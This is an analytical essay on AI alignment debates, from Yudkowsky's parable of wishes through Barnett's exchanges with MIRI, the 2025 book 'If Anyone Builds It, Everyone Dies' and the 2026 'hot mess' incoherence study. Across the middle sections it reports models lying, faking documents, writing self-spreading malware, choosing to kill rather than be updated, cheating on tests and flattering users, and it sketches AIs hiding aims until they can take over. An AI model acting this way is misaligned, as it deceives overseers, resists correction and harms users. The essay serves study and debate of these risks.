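In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has a machine that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. The machine doesn't understand English, so he shows it her photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can foresee which of their values a plan will violate.

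In May 2024 he added a note saying the essay was about how much information human values contain, which matters because somebody has to get all of it into what a superintelligence wants. He denied that the essay was about what a superintelligence could understand, and pointed out that the machine in the story isn't an AI. The last point is weak, since readers had always taken the story as a parable about AI. But he is right that the story contains no prediction about understanding, because the machine understands nothing.

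MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, reposted the essay for discussion. In the only reply, a reader anticipated Barnett by suggesting that an AI be taught psychology before being asked for anything it could misunderstand.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that kind of suggestion in a September 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that programmers would write an AI's goals while it was still simple, and that it would keep pursuing them after it had become clever enough to see what the programmers had got wrong. They could not just tell it to become good once it understood goodness, because they would have to write that instruction in code too. Barnett pointed out that Bensinger's genie does care about its goals. It goes wrong because people wrote them badly, and Barnett thinks GPT-4 has reduced the difficulty of writing them well.

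Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that pursues the goal of making people happy by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. It may know that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Later in the book, he argued that programmers cannot put the problem off until the AI easily understands what they intend, because by then it would resist any change to its goals.

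Soares's 2016 paper on value learning supports both sides. Soares warned in the abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". But he also wrote in the paper that human preferences are complex and often contradictory, and that extracting them safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett quoted the second passage, and Soares replied with the first.

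The 2017 version of MIRI's agenda contains the same pair of claims. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that an AI must be built to pursue the intended goals as well as work them out. Their example was contraception, which Soares used again in 2022 to argue for the sharp left turn. They also said that writing out human intentions in a form a machine can use is implausible even for simple tasks, so they proposed that the AI learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognise cats.

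In a talk that year, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first problem, he said, was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered in the comments under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He considers such prediction straightforward in theory, but thinks shaping an AI's preferences is hard. He thinks the complexity of human values makes this harder, because developers have to instil something large and detailed when they cannot reliably instil anything. He compared progress on prediction to better ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings if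 anyone could build one. He also admitted that "nobody actually predicted GPT-4", so the old explanations contain no warning that a model well short of superintelligence might predict human judgements well.

Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. This is true of Yudkowsky's remarks about superintelligence, but his ball-bearings example does answer Barnett, because a machine part can be necessary and still be a small part of the difficulty of building the machine.

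Soares said much the same in his own reply, and estimated that choosing a goal is less than a fifth of the problem. He also thought Barnett had mistaken what is hard about choosing one. Soares wants a goal that a superintelligence could pursue with all its power and still produce a good future. He thinks people's answers to moral dilemmas do not contain such a goal, even though any competent adult knows, for example, to call an ambulance for a woman in labour if the car has a flat tyre.

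The dispute over who believed what in 2015 matters because it determines how much they should now change their minds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good outcome requires both a correct description of human values and an AI that pursues what is described. The chance of getting the AI to pursue it is 20%. Someone who thought a correct description had a 30% chance would have put the chance of a good outcome at 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. If GPT-4 raises the chance of a correct description to 95%, that estimate should rise to 19%. Someone who started at 90% should move only from 18% to 19%. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger say in effect that they started near 90%, while Barnett thinks their writings fit a much lower figure.

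### Asking a model what is good

Barnett accepted a reader's summary of his idea, which was that human values may be too complex for anyone to write down, but a programmer can write a very short program that asks GPT what is good. A defender of MIRI replied that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Critics of this analogy pointed out that a person on the phone is slower than the AI, lacks its context and couldn't absorb all of it, while a language model built into the system would share the system's knowledge and could judge every step.

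A bigger worry is that a judge may fail when something powerful searches for whatever it rates highest. KataGo judged Go positions better than any human, but its estimates were badly wrong in positions that an adversary had learned to seek out. A model could likewise answer everyday moral questions well but badly overrate the few strange outcomes that a superintelligence would find. GPT-4's good answers don't test this, but researchers could test it on present systems by training one model to find outcomes that another wrongly approves of.

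Another participant explained why understanding alone may not help. Suppose that training tends to produce simple goals, and that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability. An AI that knows little about the world might need 1,000 bits to specify human values and 980 to specify some other goal that earns the same reward in training. An AI that knows a lot might need only 40 bits for human values and 20 for the other goal, because it can refer to concepts it already has. Human values are now far easier to specify, but the other goal is still 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Barnett's case would be much stronger if better understanding also narrowed the gap, since with a gap of 3 bits the other goal would be only 8 times as likely.

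Bensinger had repeated MIRI's argument that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. A commenter called 1a3orn replied that training can narrow this gap because developers decide what it rewards. If half the examples reward doing the right thing, a bad preference lowers the model's reward as much as a false belief does. 1a3orn added that the corrections become finer as the model improves, so a model that has learned not to lie can then learn the exceptions. Bensinger responded with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and pleases its trainers only to achieve that, so no reward can remove the goal. Such an AI is possible, but the example assumes that it already has its own goal and plans around its training. The two disagree about whether ordinary training produces such an AI.

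John Wentworth went further and argued that a model's answers are almost no evidence. He imagined an impossibly fast computer running a program that simulates the physics of the universe from a vast number of starting points, keeps the simulations that match the text it has received, and uses them to predict more text. The program would answer moral questions as people do, yet it would contain only simulated particles and no concept of human values that an engineer could find and turn into a goal.

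The example proves that good answers don't guarantee a usable concept. But nobody can build Wentworth's program, and a real model with limited memory probably has to summarise people in terms somewhat like our own, so good answers should still be some evidence of a usable concept. Wentworth agreed that studies of what happens inside a model would be one kind of relevant evidence, and mentioned Alex Turner's work, which redirected a maze-solving network by changing its activations. But he added that, on MIRI's view, even this would be very weak evidence, because MIRI expects AI to change abruptly as it becomes more capable. This is the deferral reply again, and it undoes most of his concession.

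### Consistent, vague or revised

MIRI's writers have consistently said that an AI could understand us without caring about us. Bensinger, Bostrom and Soares all made this distinction before anyone had built a language model that could hold a conversation. GPT-4 is compatible with what they wrote, and they wrote it too early to have been explaining GPT-4 away.

But they were wrong about the order of events. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's line that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". One participant in the 2023 argument read the line as a claim that superintelligence would follow within decades, which could still come true. Bensinger granted in 2023 that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language skills so early, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI", but he denied that it made alignment much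 easier.

The order matters more than he allowed, because Bostrom's point about timing depends on it. If an AI understands our intentions only once it is strong enough to resist us, nobody can use that understanding to correct its goals. OpenAI could still retrain a model that understood most everyday intentions. This removes one reason for expecting the problem to be hard, though others remain. Another critic, gallabytes, suggested under Barnett's post that developers could make AIs think out loud in text that people can read. Bensinger answered that MIRI had started a project on this but still did not think it solved a major part of the problem.

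Yudkowsky revised his views in response to language models. He called them a small reason for hope, because English sentences might become central to an AI's reasoning. He thought the success of deep learning was a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how such systems work. So he treats present AI as relevant, but gives much more weight to how it is built than to how it behaves.

The older texts are too vague about partial success to show how far GPT-4 should have changed anyone's mind. In 2007 Yudkowsky asked for an entire human morality, and in 2022 he asked only for an AI that would not kill everyone. An Arbital article on value identification set a standard that sounds higher than either, a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. Barnett objects that humanity can survive without an AI that meets the Arbital standard,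 and that if ordinary human judgement is enough, GPT-4 nearly meets the requirement. None of these writers had said how much of the problem would be left once a machine could judge everyday cases about as well as a person can.

MIRI's emphasis did shift. The burning building and the broom filling the cauldron are both stories about a badly specified goal, and someone who learned the subject from them would have expected AI to fail by doing exactly what we asked. Bensinger explained under Barnett's post that the cauldron story was meant to show how hard it is to define even a small task so that an AI pursuing it to the limit does no harm, and was never about misunderstanding words. But he also said that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of getting an AI to adopt the intended goal.

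A year later Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his point without the focus on MIRI. He wrote that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly expected an AI to follow its instructions rigidly to a destructive extreme, and that language models usually do what the user meant. This version is easier to defend. Someone can still answer, as one commenter imagined MIRI doing, that ordinary engineering will stop working once AIs make plans that humans cannot supervise. That may be true, but the stories of the broom and the burning building did not include that condition.

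Barnett also pressed Soares to predict something that people can do and language models won't be able to do by 2028. Soares said he did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what a superintelligence should do, to come up with any of the indirect answers that researchers have since proposed, such as having it work out what people would want if they knew more. He warned that this only loosely tested the ability he cared about. The test would also be expensive, and a failure might only show that the models lacked originality.

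Vojta Kovarik, who also thinks the argument was never about prediction, suggested an easier test that anyone can try on each new model. He accepts that current language models care about our preferences, but doubts that this would survive in a much more powerful AI. He would change his mind to some extent if developers made a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

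## The 2025 book and the charge of unfalsifiability

Kovarik suggested watching each new model for signs that its good behaviour is fragile. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that watching can't settle the matter, because nobody can safely test the AI that most needs to behave well. Two months later, Matthew Barnett and two colleagues replied that the book's case is unfalsifiable.

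### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the earlier period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the later one, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill us, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but those ideas have to work on the first attempt in the later one.

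*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you are thinking of putting your co-worker Bob in charge of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job. A real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament, and Bob has never had that option.

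Researchers might try to trick an AI into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for fake weapons is less clever than the one that has to be safe. Researchers might also study an AI's internal states to work out how it would think if it really could take over. But that requires a theory of how its mind works and how it will change as it becomes more capable, and the theory would not be fully tested until the AI could take over.

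The 2025 book acknowledges that people call its argument unscientific. It replies that testing under the conditions that matter is sometimes impossible. Designers of space probes face this problem, and they occasionally succeed on the first try because they understand what they are building. A footnote imagines aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. In this scenario, scientists have just discovered Newton's mechanics and have many correct predictions to support it. They would still fail, because the theory breaks down near the speed of light, and the only warnings are small anomalies such as the drift in Mercury's orbit.

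The footnote shows that a theory can pass a thousand tests and fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. Newton's laws also held for planets far beyond any that he knew. And astronomers on Earth could see the drift in Mercury's orbit. If the analogy with Newton's theory holds for present AI systems, someone who studies them closely has a chance of finding a similar anomaly, and a long search that finds none should be some evidence that there isn't one.

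### The essay of November 2025

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the book's predictions should come from a theory that has some support from systems people can examine. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence. But they write that a theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They consider the book's method closer to theology than to science. By their count, the book's main chapter on misalignment contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but effectively no empirical research.

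Whether the charge is fair depends on the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods give AIs strange drives, which people can check on existing models. They also claim that a superintelligence with such drives would kill everyone, which nobody can check directly until it is too late.

Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that AI this capable would be easy to make friendly, and that they have always claimed afterwards that their theory allowed for what happened. The complaint about prediction is largely right, as Yudkowsky conceded when he said that nobody had predicted GPT-4. The charge of hindsight is only partly fair. MIRI's writers had distinguished understanding people from caring about them years before, but they had never said how well a model would have to behave, or in what conditions, to count against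 their theory.

According to the essay, the theory most naturally predicts AIs that plot to kill everyone, but people rarely if ever catch one doing so. S.K., who posted a copy of the essay on LessWrong with objections after each passage, replied that no known model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by destroying them. This is a good reason not to expect such plots yet, so their absence is weak evidence for either side.

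The three essayists run Mechanize, a company working to automate software engineering and eventually "all valuable work in the economy". Some readers of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum distrusted the argument for that reason. Barnett replied that he had formed his views before he planned to start a company, though he granted that he stands to profit from them far more than Yudkowsky does from his. Another reader pointed out that MIRI's income also depends on people's fear of AI. By early February 2026 Yudkowsky had joined this part of the discussion. He said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. He did not discuss whether anyone could test the book's claims in that part of the exchange.

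### Six kinds of misbehaviour

The nearest thing to an empirical case that Barnett and colleagues found was in the online supplement. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose strange drives happen to produce helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions. Both would be helpful most of the time, so they look at unusual conditions and list six kinds of case:

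- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, "or at least acted out", a willingness to kill a human rather than let someone update them.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when he caught it and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
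- Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, in cases that Yudkowsky and Soares link to psychosis and suicide.

They write that these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts and contradict the companies' view that AIs are easy to make nice.

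The sixth supports their argument most. ChatGPT will say, if asked, that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, yet it has encouraged them hours into a conversation with such a person. Yudkowsky and Soares call this early evidence that an AI can know what is friendly without acting on it. But they allow that ChatGPT may in some sense forget what it knows during a long conversation, and forgetting wouldn't be a strange drive.

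The Opus 4 case is weaker than it looks. Anthropic reported that the released model rarely took the most extreme actions and was hard to provoke into them, although it took them more often than earlier models did. Further work before release therefore seems to have removed much of the behaviour, but Yudkowsky and Soares would ask whether it removed the cause.

### When friendly talk can count for little

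On the same page, they write that a model's insistence that it is friendly is "not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it until it said so. They can consistently discount this good behaviour while counting bad behaviour as evidence, because the likelihood-ratio rule applies to each kind of test separately. Polite conversation hardly distinguishes a kind model from one with strange drives, but behaviour under pressure might.

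So the combination is consistent if Yudkowsky and Soares also count the times models behaved well under pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory tests a model in twenty independent high-pressure scenarios. A model with strange drives misbehaves in 30% of them and a well-meaning model in 10%, perhaps through confusion. Each bad result multiplies the odds on strange drives by 3, and each good result multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. The table starts from a probability of 50%.

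| Bad results out of twenty | Probability of strange drives, counting only the bad results | Probability of strange drives, counting all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 96% | 27% |
| 4 | 99% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 85% |

Like the middle column, the six cases show that models misbehave, but apart from the scenario with ten models, they don't show how many models behaved well in similar conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Claude appears so often because only Anthropic runs the relevant experiments, which would mean that nobody is at fault for the missing results.

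The same rule applies to excuses. Someone can explain away a model's good behavior in a staged scenario by saying that it knew it was being watched, and can just as fairly explain away a model's choice to kill in a staged scenario by saying that it knew nobody would die. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for that second possibility with the words "or at least acted out", and it makes the second case on their list weaker evidence than it first appears.

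Barnett and colleagues object to discounting an AI's friendly talk, using the example of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. Even if most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous, nobody would suspect her without specific evidence. This is a good objection to one step in the supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that most possible goals behind friendly role-play would lead to disaster. A count of possible goals doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce each one. But we trust the co-worker because we know a great deal about people who bake for their colleagues, and nobody has comparable experience of what motivates an AI. The supplement's argument also doesn't require the AI to be hiding bad motives, since an AI with strange drives may be sincerely helpful until it has options it likes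 better.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against assuming confidently that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence, since AIs may rewrite themselves or a new kind of AI may replace them. This caution should apply to alarming lessons as well as reassuring ones. Elsewhere in the supplement, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they say that training a young AI to act in a certain way has little bearing on what it will pursue once mature. Yet in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* they expect the odd behaviour at the fringes to become prominent. Both claims can be true if the odd behaviour reveals a model's drives and the trained behaviour hides them. Researchers could look for signs of this now by checking whether the odd behaviour grows and the trained behaviour fades as one family of models becomes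 more capable.

### Human or alien

Barnett and colleagues accept the six cases but draw the opposite conclusion. They call all these behaviours distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, as it is among people. They think we can learn little from examples that depend on jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules, because there is no reason to expect that a superintelligence will face inputs chosen to make it fail.

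S.K. replied that Grok's case involved no jailbreak. Someone at xAI, S.K. said, had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. also mentioned GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which it urged users to post about on Reddit. The supplement contains other examples that Barnett and colleagues don't discuss and that are hard to call distinctly human. Language models talking to each other can drift into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them.

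For some of the six cases, neither label explains much. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them, and one rewarded for pleasing users may learn to flatter them. Someone who knew how the model was trained could have guessed this without a theory of human or alien minds. These cases do support the view that training gives an AI goals slightly different from those its developers intended, which is a weaker claim than that it has alien drives.

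Yudkowsky and Soares have another answer to the human reading. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they say that a language model swaps easily between characters, or masks, and that the machinery choosing the mask is what matters. If so, a human-like mask doesn't make the machinery human. But "MechaHitler" was a mask too, and Opus 4's blackmailer may have been another. These cases show that the machinery can choose a terrible mask, but they don't show what it was aiming for.

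Whether an AI's preferences count as alien may matter less than both sides suppose. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot easily say this, since they favour making people more intelligent. S.K. answered that enhanced people would keep most human instincts and would have to win each other over before they could do much harm. Conversely, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that AIs with alien motives might still be reliable enough to use, but calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such AIs to turn down power over humans.

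### Iteration and the one attempt

Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer in the same way, because they doubt that a sharp line separates the time before AIs can overpower people from the time after. They say Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others. During that stage, they argue, people will be able to observe problems and correct them. They cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which came from releasing models and patching faults, without a general solution to alignment.

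Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, had already made a similar case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He called the book's picture "anti empirical" because he thought no advance in alignment could change the authors' minds if every advance belonged to the time before AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky appears to have written the top comment, which replied that the gap is between failures you can learn from and failures that kill the observer, and that gradual progress from one to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them".

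That is correct, but it leaves open how hard the generalising will be. Another participant in the discussion under Barak's post observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the two places seldom differ in ways that affect the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares have a plausible candidate for a difference that does matter, since an AI gains by betraying people only once it can win. Barak replied by giving Bob a longer career, as an intern, then a manager, then perhaps the real mayor of a town, before anyone let him run a country. To fool everyone, all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Barak could imagine disaster, but he thought it would come after humanity "had many shots and missed them all".

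One commenter described how gradual progress could still end in a sudden change of behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it believes the chance is 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and tries on day 23. A careful company might fool it into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it tries on day 18. The company then has an 82% chance of stopping the AI and being able to study it, and an 18% chance of losing everything. Barak objected that the example assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. If many copies from several companies were making such calculations, he expected some to make mistakes and covert goals to cause smaller problems first. His own team had already observed some covert behaviour in models.

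Others thought the smaller trouble might go unseen. One pictured a situation in which every AI above a certain level of ability can wait undetected, but none can take over until a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the AIs that failed to hide. Another, who seems to have worked with Barak on that research, expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models learned to recognise tests and companies trained away whatever they saw, which would look like progress.

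A further comment gave a more careful version of the book's point than the phrase "one try" does. Humanity may succeed many times, but a single failure would be final. If each of ten generations of superintelligence had an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten were safe would be about 60%. Iteration helps if each success improves the odds for the next generation, and the essayists have evidence of such improvement in systems too weak to kill anyone.

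Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change the worried side's expectations. One commenter said he would look for almost no failures on safety tests, no lies in the model's written reasoning, no deleted codebases and no users driven to psychosis. He would also have accepted a complete explanation of the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, but he said even this probably wouldn't change his overall view. Another commenter warned him that researchers who try to drive failure rates to zero will mistake lower rates for progress.

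## Do more capable models behave more coherently?

Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change the worried side's expectations, and coherence is one candidate. If agent foundations describes what AI is becoming, more capable models should behave more like agents with one consistent set of goals, and researchers can look for that trend without a superintelligence. Yudkowsky made a similar claim in the title of a 2015 Arbital article, "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent", though "sufficiently" allows for the trend to start only at high levels of capability.

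### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google, proposed the opposite trend on his blog. He thought that most fears of misaligned superintelligence rest on an unstated assumption that a very intelligent AI will also pursue one goal single-mindedly. His "hot mess theory" is that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He argued that people, the most intelligent animals, change their goals and sabotage themselves, and that a misbehaving language model is almost never pursuing another definite goal. He also expected a single goal to be harder for more complex systems to satisfy, because it constrains behaviour very strictly.

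He tested this with a survey of fourteen volunteers, all scientists he knew, one of whom did two jobs. Four listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organisations. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six ranked it by coherence, which he explained partly as how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of "a single fixed utility function". Nobody ranked both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the second group judged the entities that the first group thought more intelligent to be less coherent.

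Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence, perhaps because they read the question differently. A commenter later pointed out that the wording mixes two separate questions. One is whether an entity has a simple, specific goal, which is truer of a thermostat than of Google. The other is whether the entity's parts work against each other.

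He also gave reasons why his conclusion might mislead. Clever creatures may look incoherent only because we don't understand their plans. The trend may reverse at some level of intelligence, if an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more consistent. And a more capable but less coherent agent may still be more effective, because effectiveness is roughly raw ability multiplied by the fraction of it the agent applies consistently. With invented numbers, an agent with ability 10 that applies 80% of it has an effectiveness of 8, and one with ability 100 that applies 30% has an effectiveness of 30.

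Readers in 2023 responded to that last point. In a LessWrong discussion, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader took the argument to imply that stronger agents can't harm weaker ones, and called it obviously wrong when put that way. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

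Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the judges with measurements of language models. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of them. They used a standard way of dividing error. Bathroom scales that always show two kilograms too much have a bias, and scales whose readings jump around the true weight have variance. A model with only bias gives the same wrong answer each time, and a model with variance gives answers that change from one attempt to the next. The two parts add up:

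error = bias² + variance

They define incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, and 1 when its answers are right on average and all the error comes from their scatter around that average.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model answers it ten times. Each answer becomes four numbers, with 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the other three. The error of one attempt is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), so a wrong answer scores 2 and a right one 0. A model that answers A four times and B six times has an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so its bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so the model's incoherence is 0.48 / 1.2 = 40%.

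| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The models in the middle two rows are right equally often, and the one that scatters its mistakes scores higher on incoherence, as intended. The last row fits that intent less well, because a model that only ever makes one kind of mistake has an incoherence equal to the share of attempts it gets right. A model that made the same harmful choice once in a hundred attempts would score 99%.

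For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. Their main results on multiple-choice questions use a related formula based on logarithms of probabilities, and they report similar results with the squared version above.

### What the measurements showed

In the summer of 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. They ran each question at least 30 times. There were four kinds of test:

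- multiple-choice questions, from a graduate-level science test called GPQA and a general knowledge test called MMLU
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software and automatic checks score the result
- questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected
- an artificial task, in which small networks learn to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley

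On every kind of test, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. In an example they chose for being extreme, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. But among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as those with less, and their errors were much more incoherent. The same was true on SWE-bench for attempts with more actions. Setting a model to reason longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence for every model but Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question helped more, because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers. But an AI agent can't average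 over irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

The results for model size were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions. The remaining errors became less incoherent with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate for easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly for hard ones. Two older-style families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave similar results, except that Llama 3's incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

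In the artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased from 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn what to aim for before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Soares fears roughly the reverse, that abilities will generalise further than goals, but the goal in this task was a fixed point that the training data always led to.

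They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. But they exempt goals that developers specify badly in training, so their result is no reason to worry less about cases like Mickey Mouse and the broom. They worry that if a company rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as the other errors shrink.

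### What variance says about goals

The best-known criticism is a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026). RobertM accepted that incoherence rises with task length but argued that the results on model size were mixed and, if anything, leaned against the paper's claim. The more important objection is that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance, which may have little to do with whether an AI pursues goals. For example, a highly capable model with a tiny variance and a far smaller bias would count as almost completely incoherent, but that would be no reason to trust it.

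Bias and variance can both shrink while incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, rises. If a new model cuts total error from 80 to 20 and variance's share grows from 40% to 60%, bias falls from 48 to 8 and variance from 32 to 12. The same distinction applies to the objection of a commenter who found the whole idea ridiculous because AI companies are working hard to keep models on course through longer tasks. One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post that companies are reducing the total error, and that the paper is about which errors are left.

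In a separate reply, a member of the team conceded that the term "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The team had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within one attempt fit together. Hägele and colleagues later revised their wording and now summarise the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent".

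The consistency of errors within one run seems more relevant to agent foundations than their consistency across runs. An agent that competently pursued a different bad goal in each run would have high variance but might still be dangerous every time. A commenter thought such an agent would be unstable, because whatever makes it choose a new goal in each run might also make it lose track of its goal from one day to the next. That may be right, but the benchmarks don't test it.

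A model whose errors have low variance doesn't necessarily have the wrong goal either. The Go program KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones in the same way every time, which is bias, but it still plays to win.

RobertM also complained that the paper ignores AIs that hide their aims. The author who made the point about total error replied that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. That is true if the tests give the AI a reason to act. An AI waiting for a better opportunity would answer the test questions properly, and any errors it made would be unintentional.

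Even so, the result is some evidence against the picture behind the sharp left turn. The commenter who doubted that agents with changing goals would be stable argued that an AI with a powerful general ability to plan but the wrong goal should know which action serves that goal and choose it each time. Its failures should then be mostly consistent, but the failures found were mostly scattered. The commenter called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems a fair estimate. A different measure points the other way. When researchers ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, larger models' choices fit a utility function better.

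### Other explanations, and when people offered them

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) disputes the finding on reasoning length. It points out that a short argument can make only a few answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can justify almost any answer. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. To do that, Hägele and colleagues would need tasks on which a longer argument doesn't make more wrong answers look plausible.

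A third post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), suggests that a model may fail because it loses track of something it read earlier, because it never looked for information it needed, or because its values are wrong. The post predicts that losing track of information explains most of the incoherence. It proposes testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the model decides and checking whether it then chooses well, but it reports no results. If the prediction is correct, better engineering could remove most of the variance, and any bad values would then be easier to see.

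Sohl-Dickstein said in 2023 that the trend might reverse, so nobody invented that possibility to explain away the 2026 result. He wrote that if intelligence and coherence start to rise together, we should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment. He also said that incoherent agents could be more effective, a point his readers pressed. The complaints about the measure and the questions came after the result, because nobody had seen the experiments before then.

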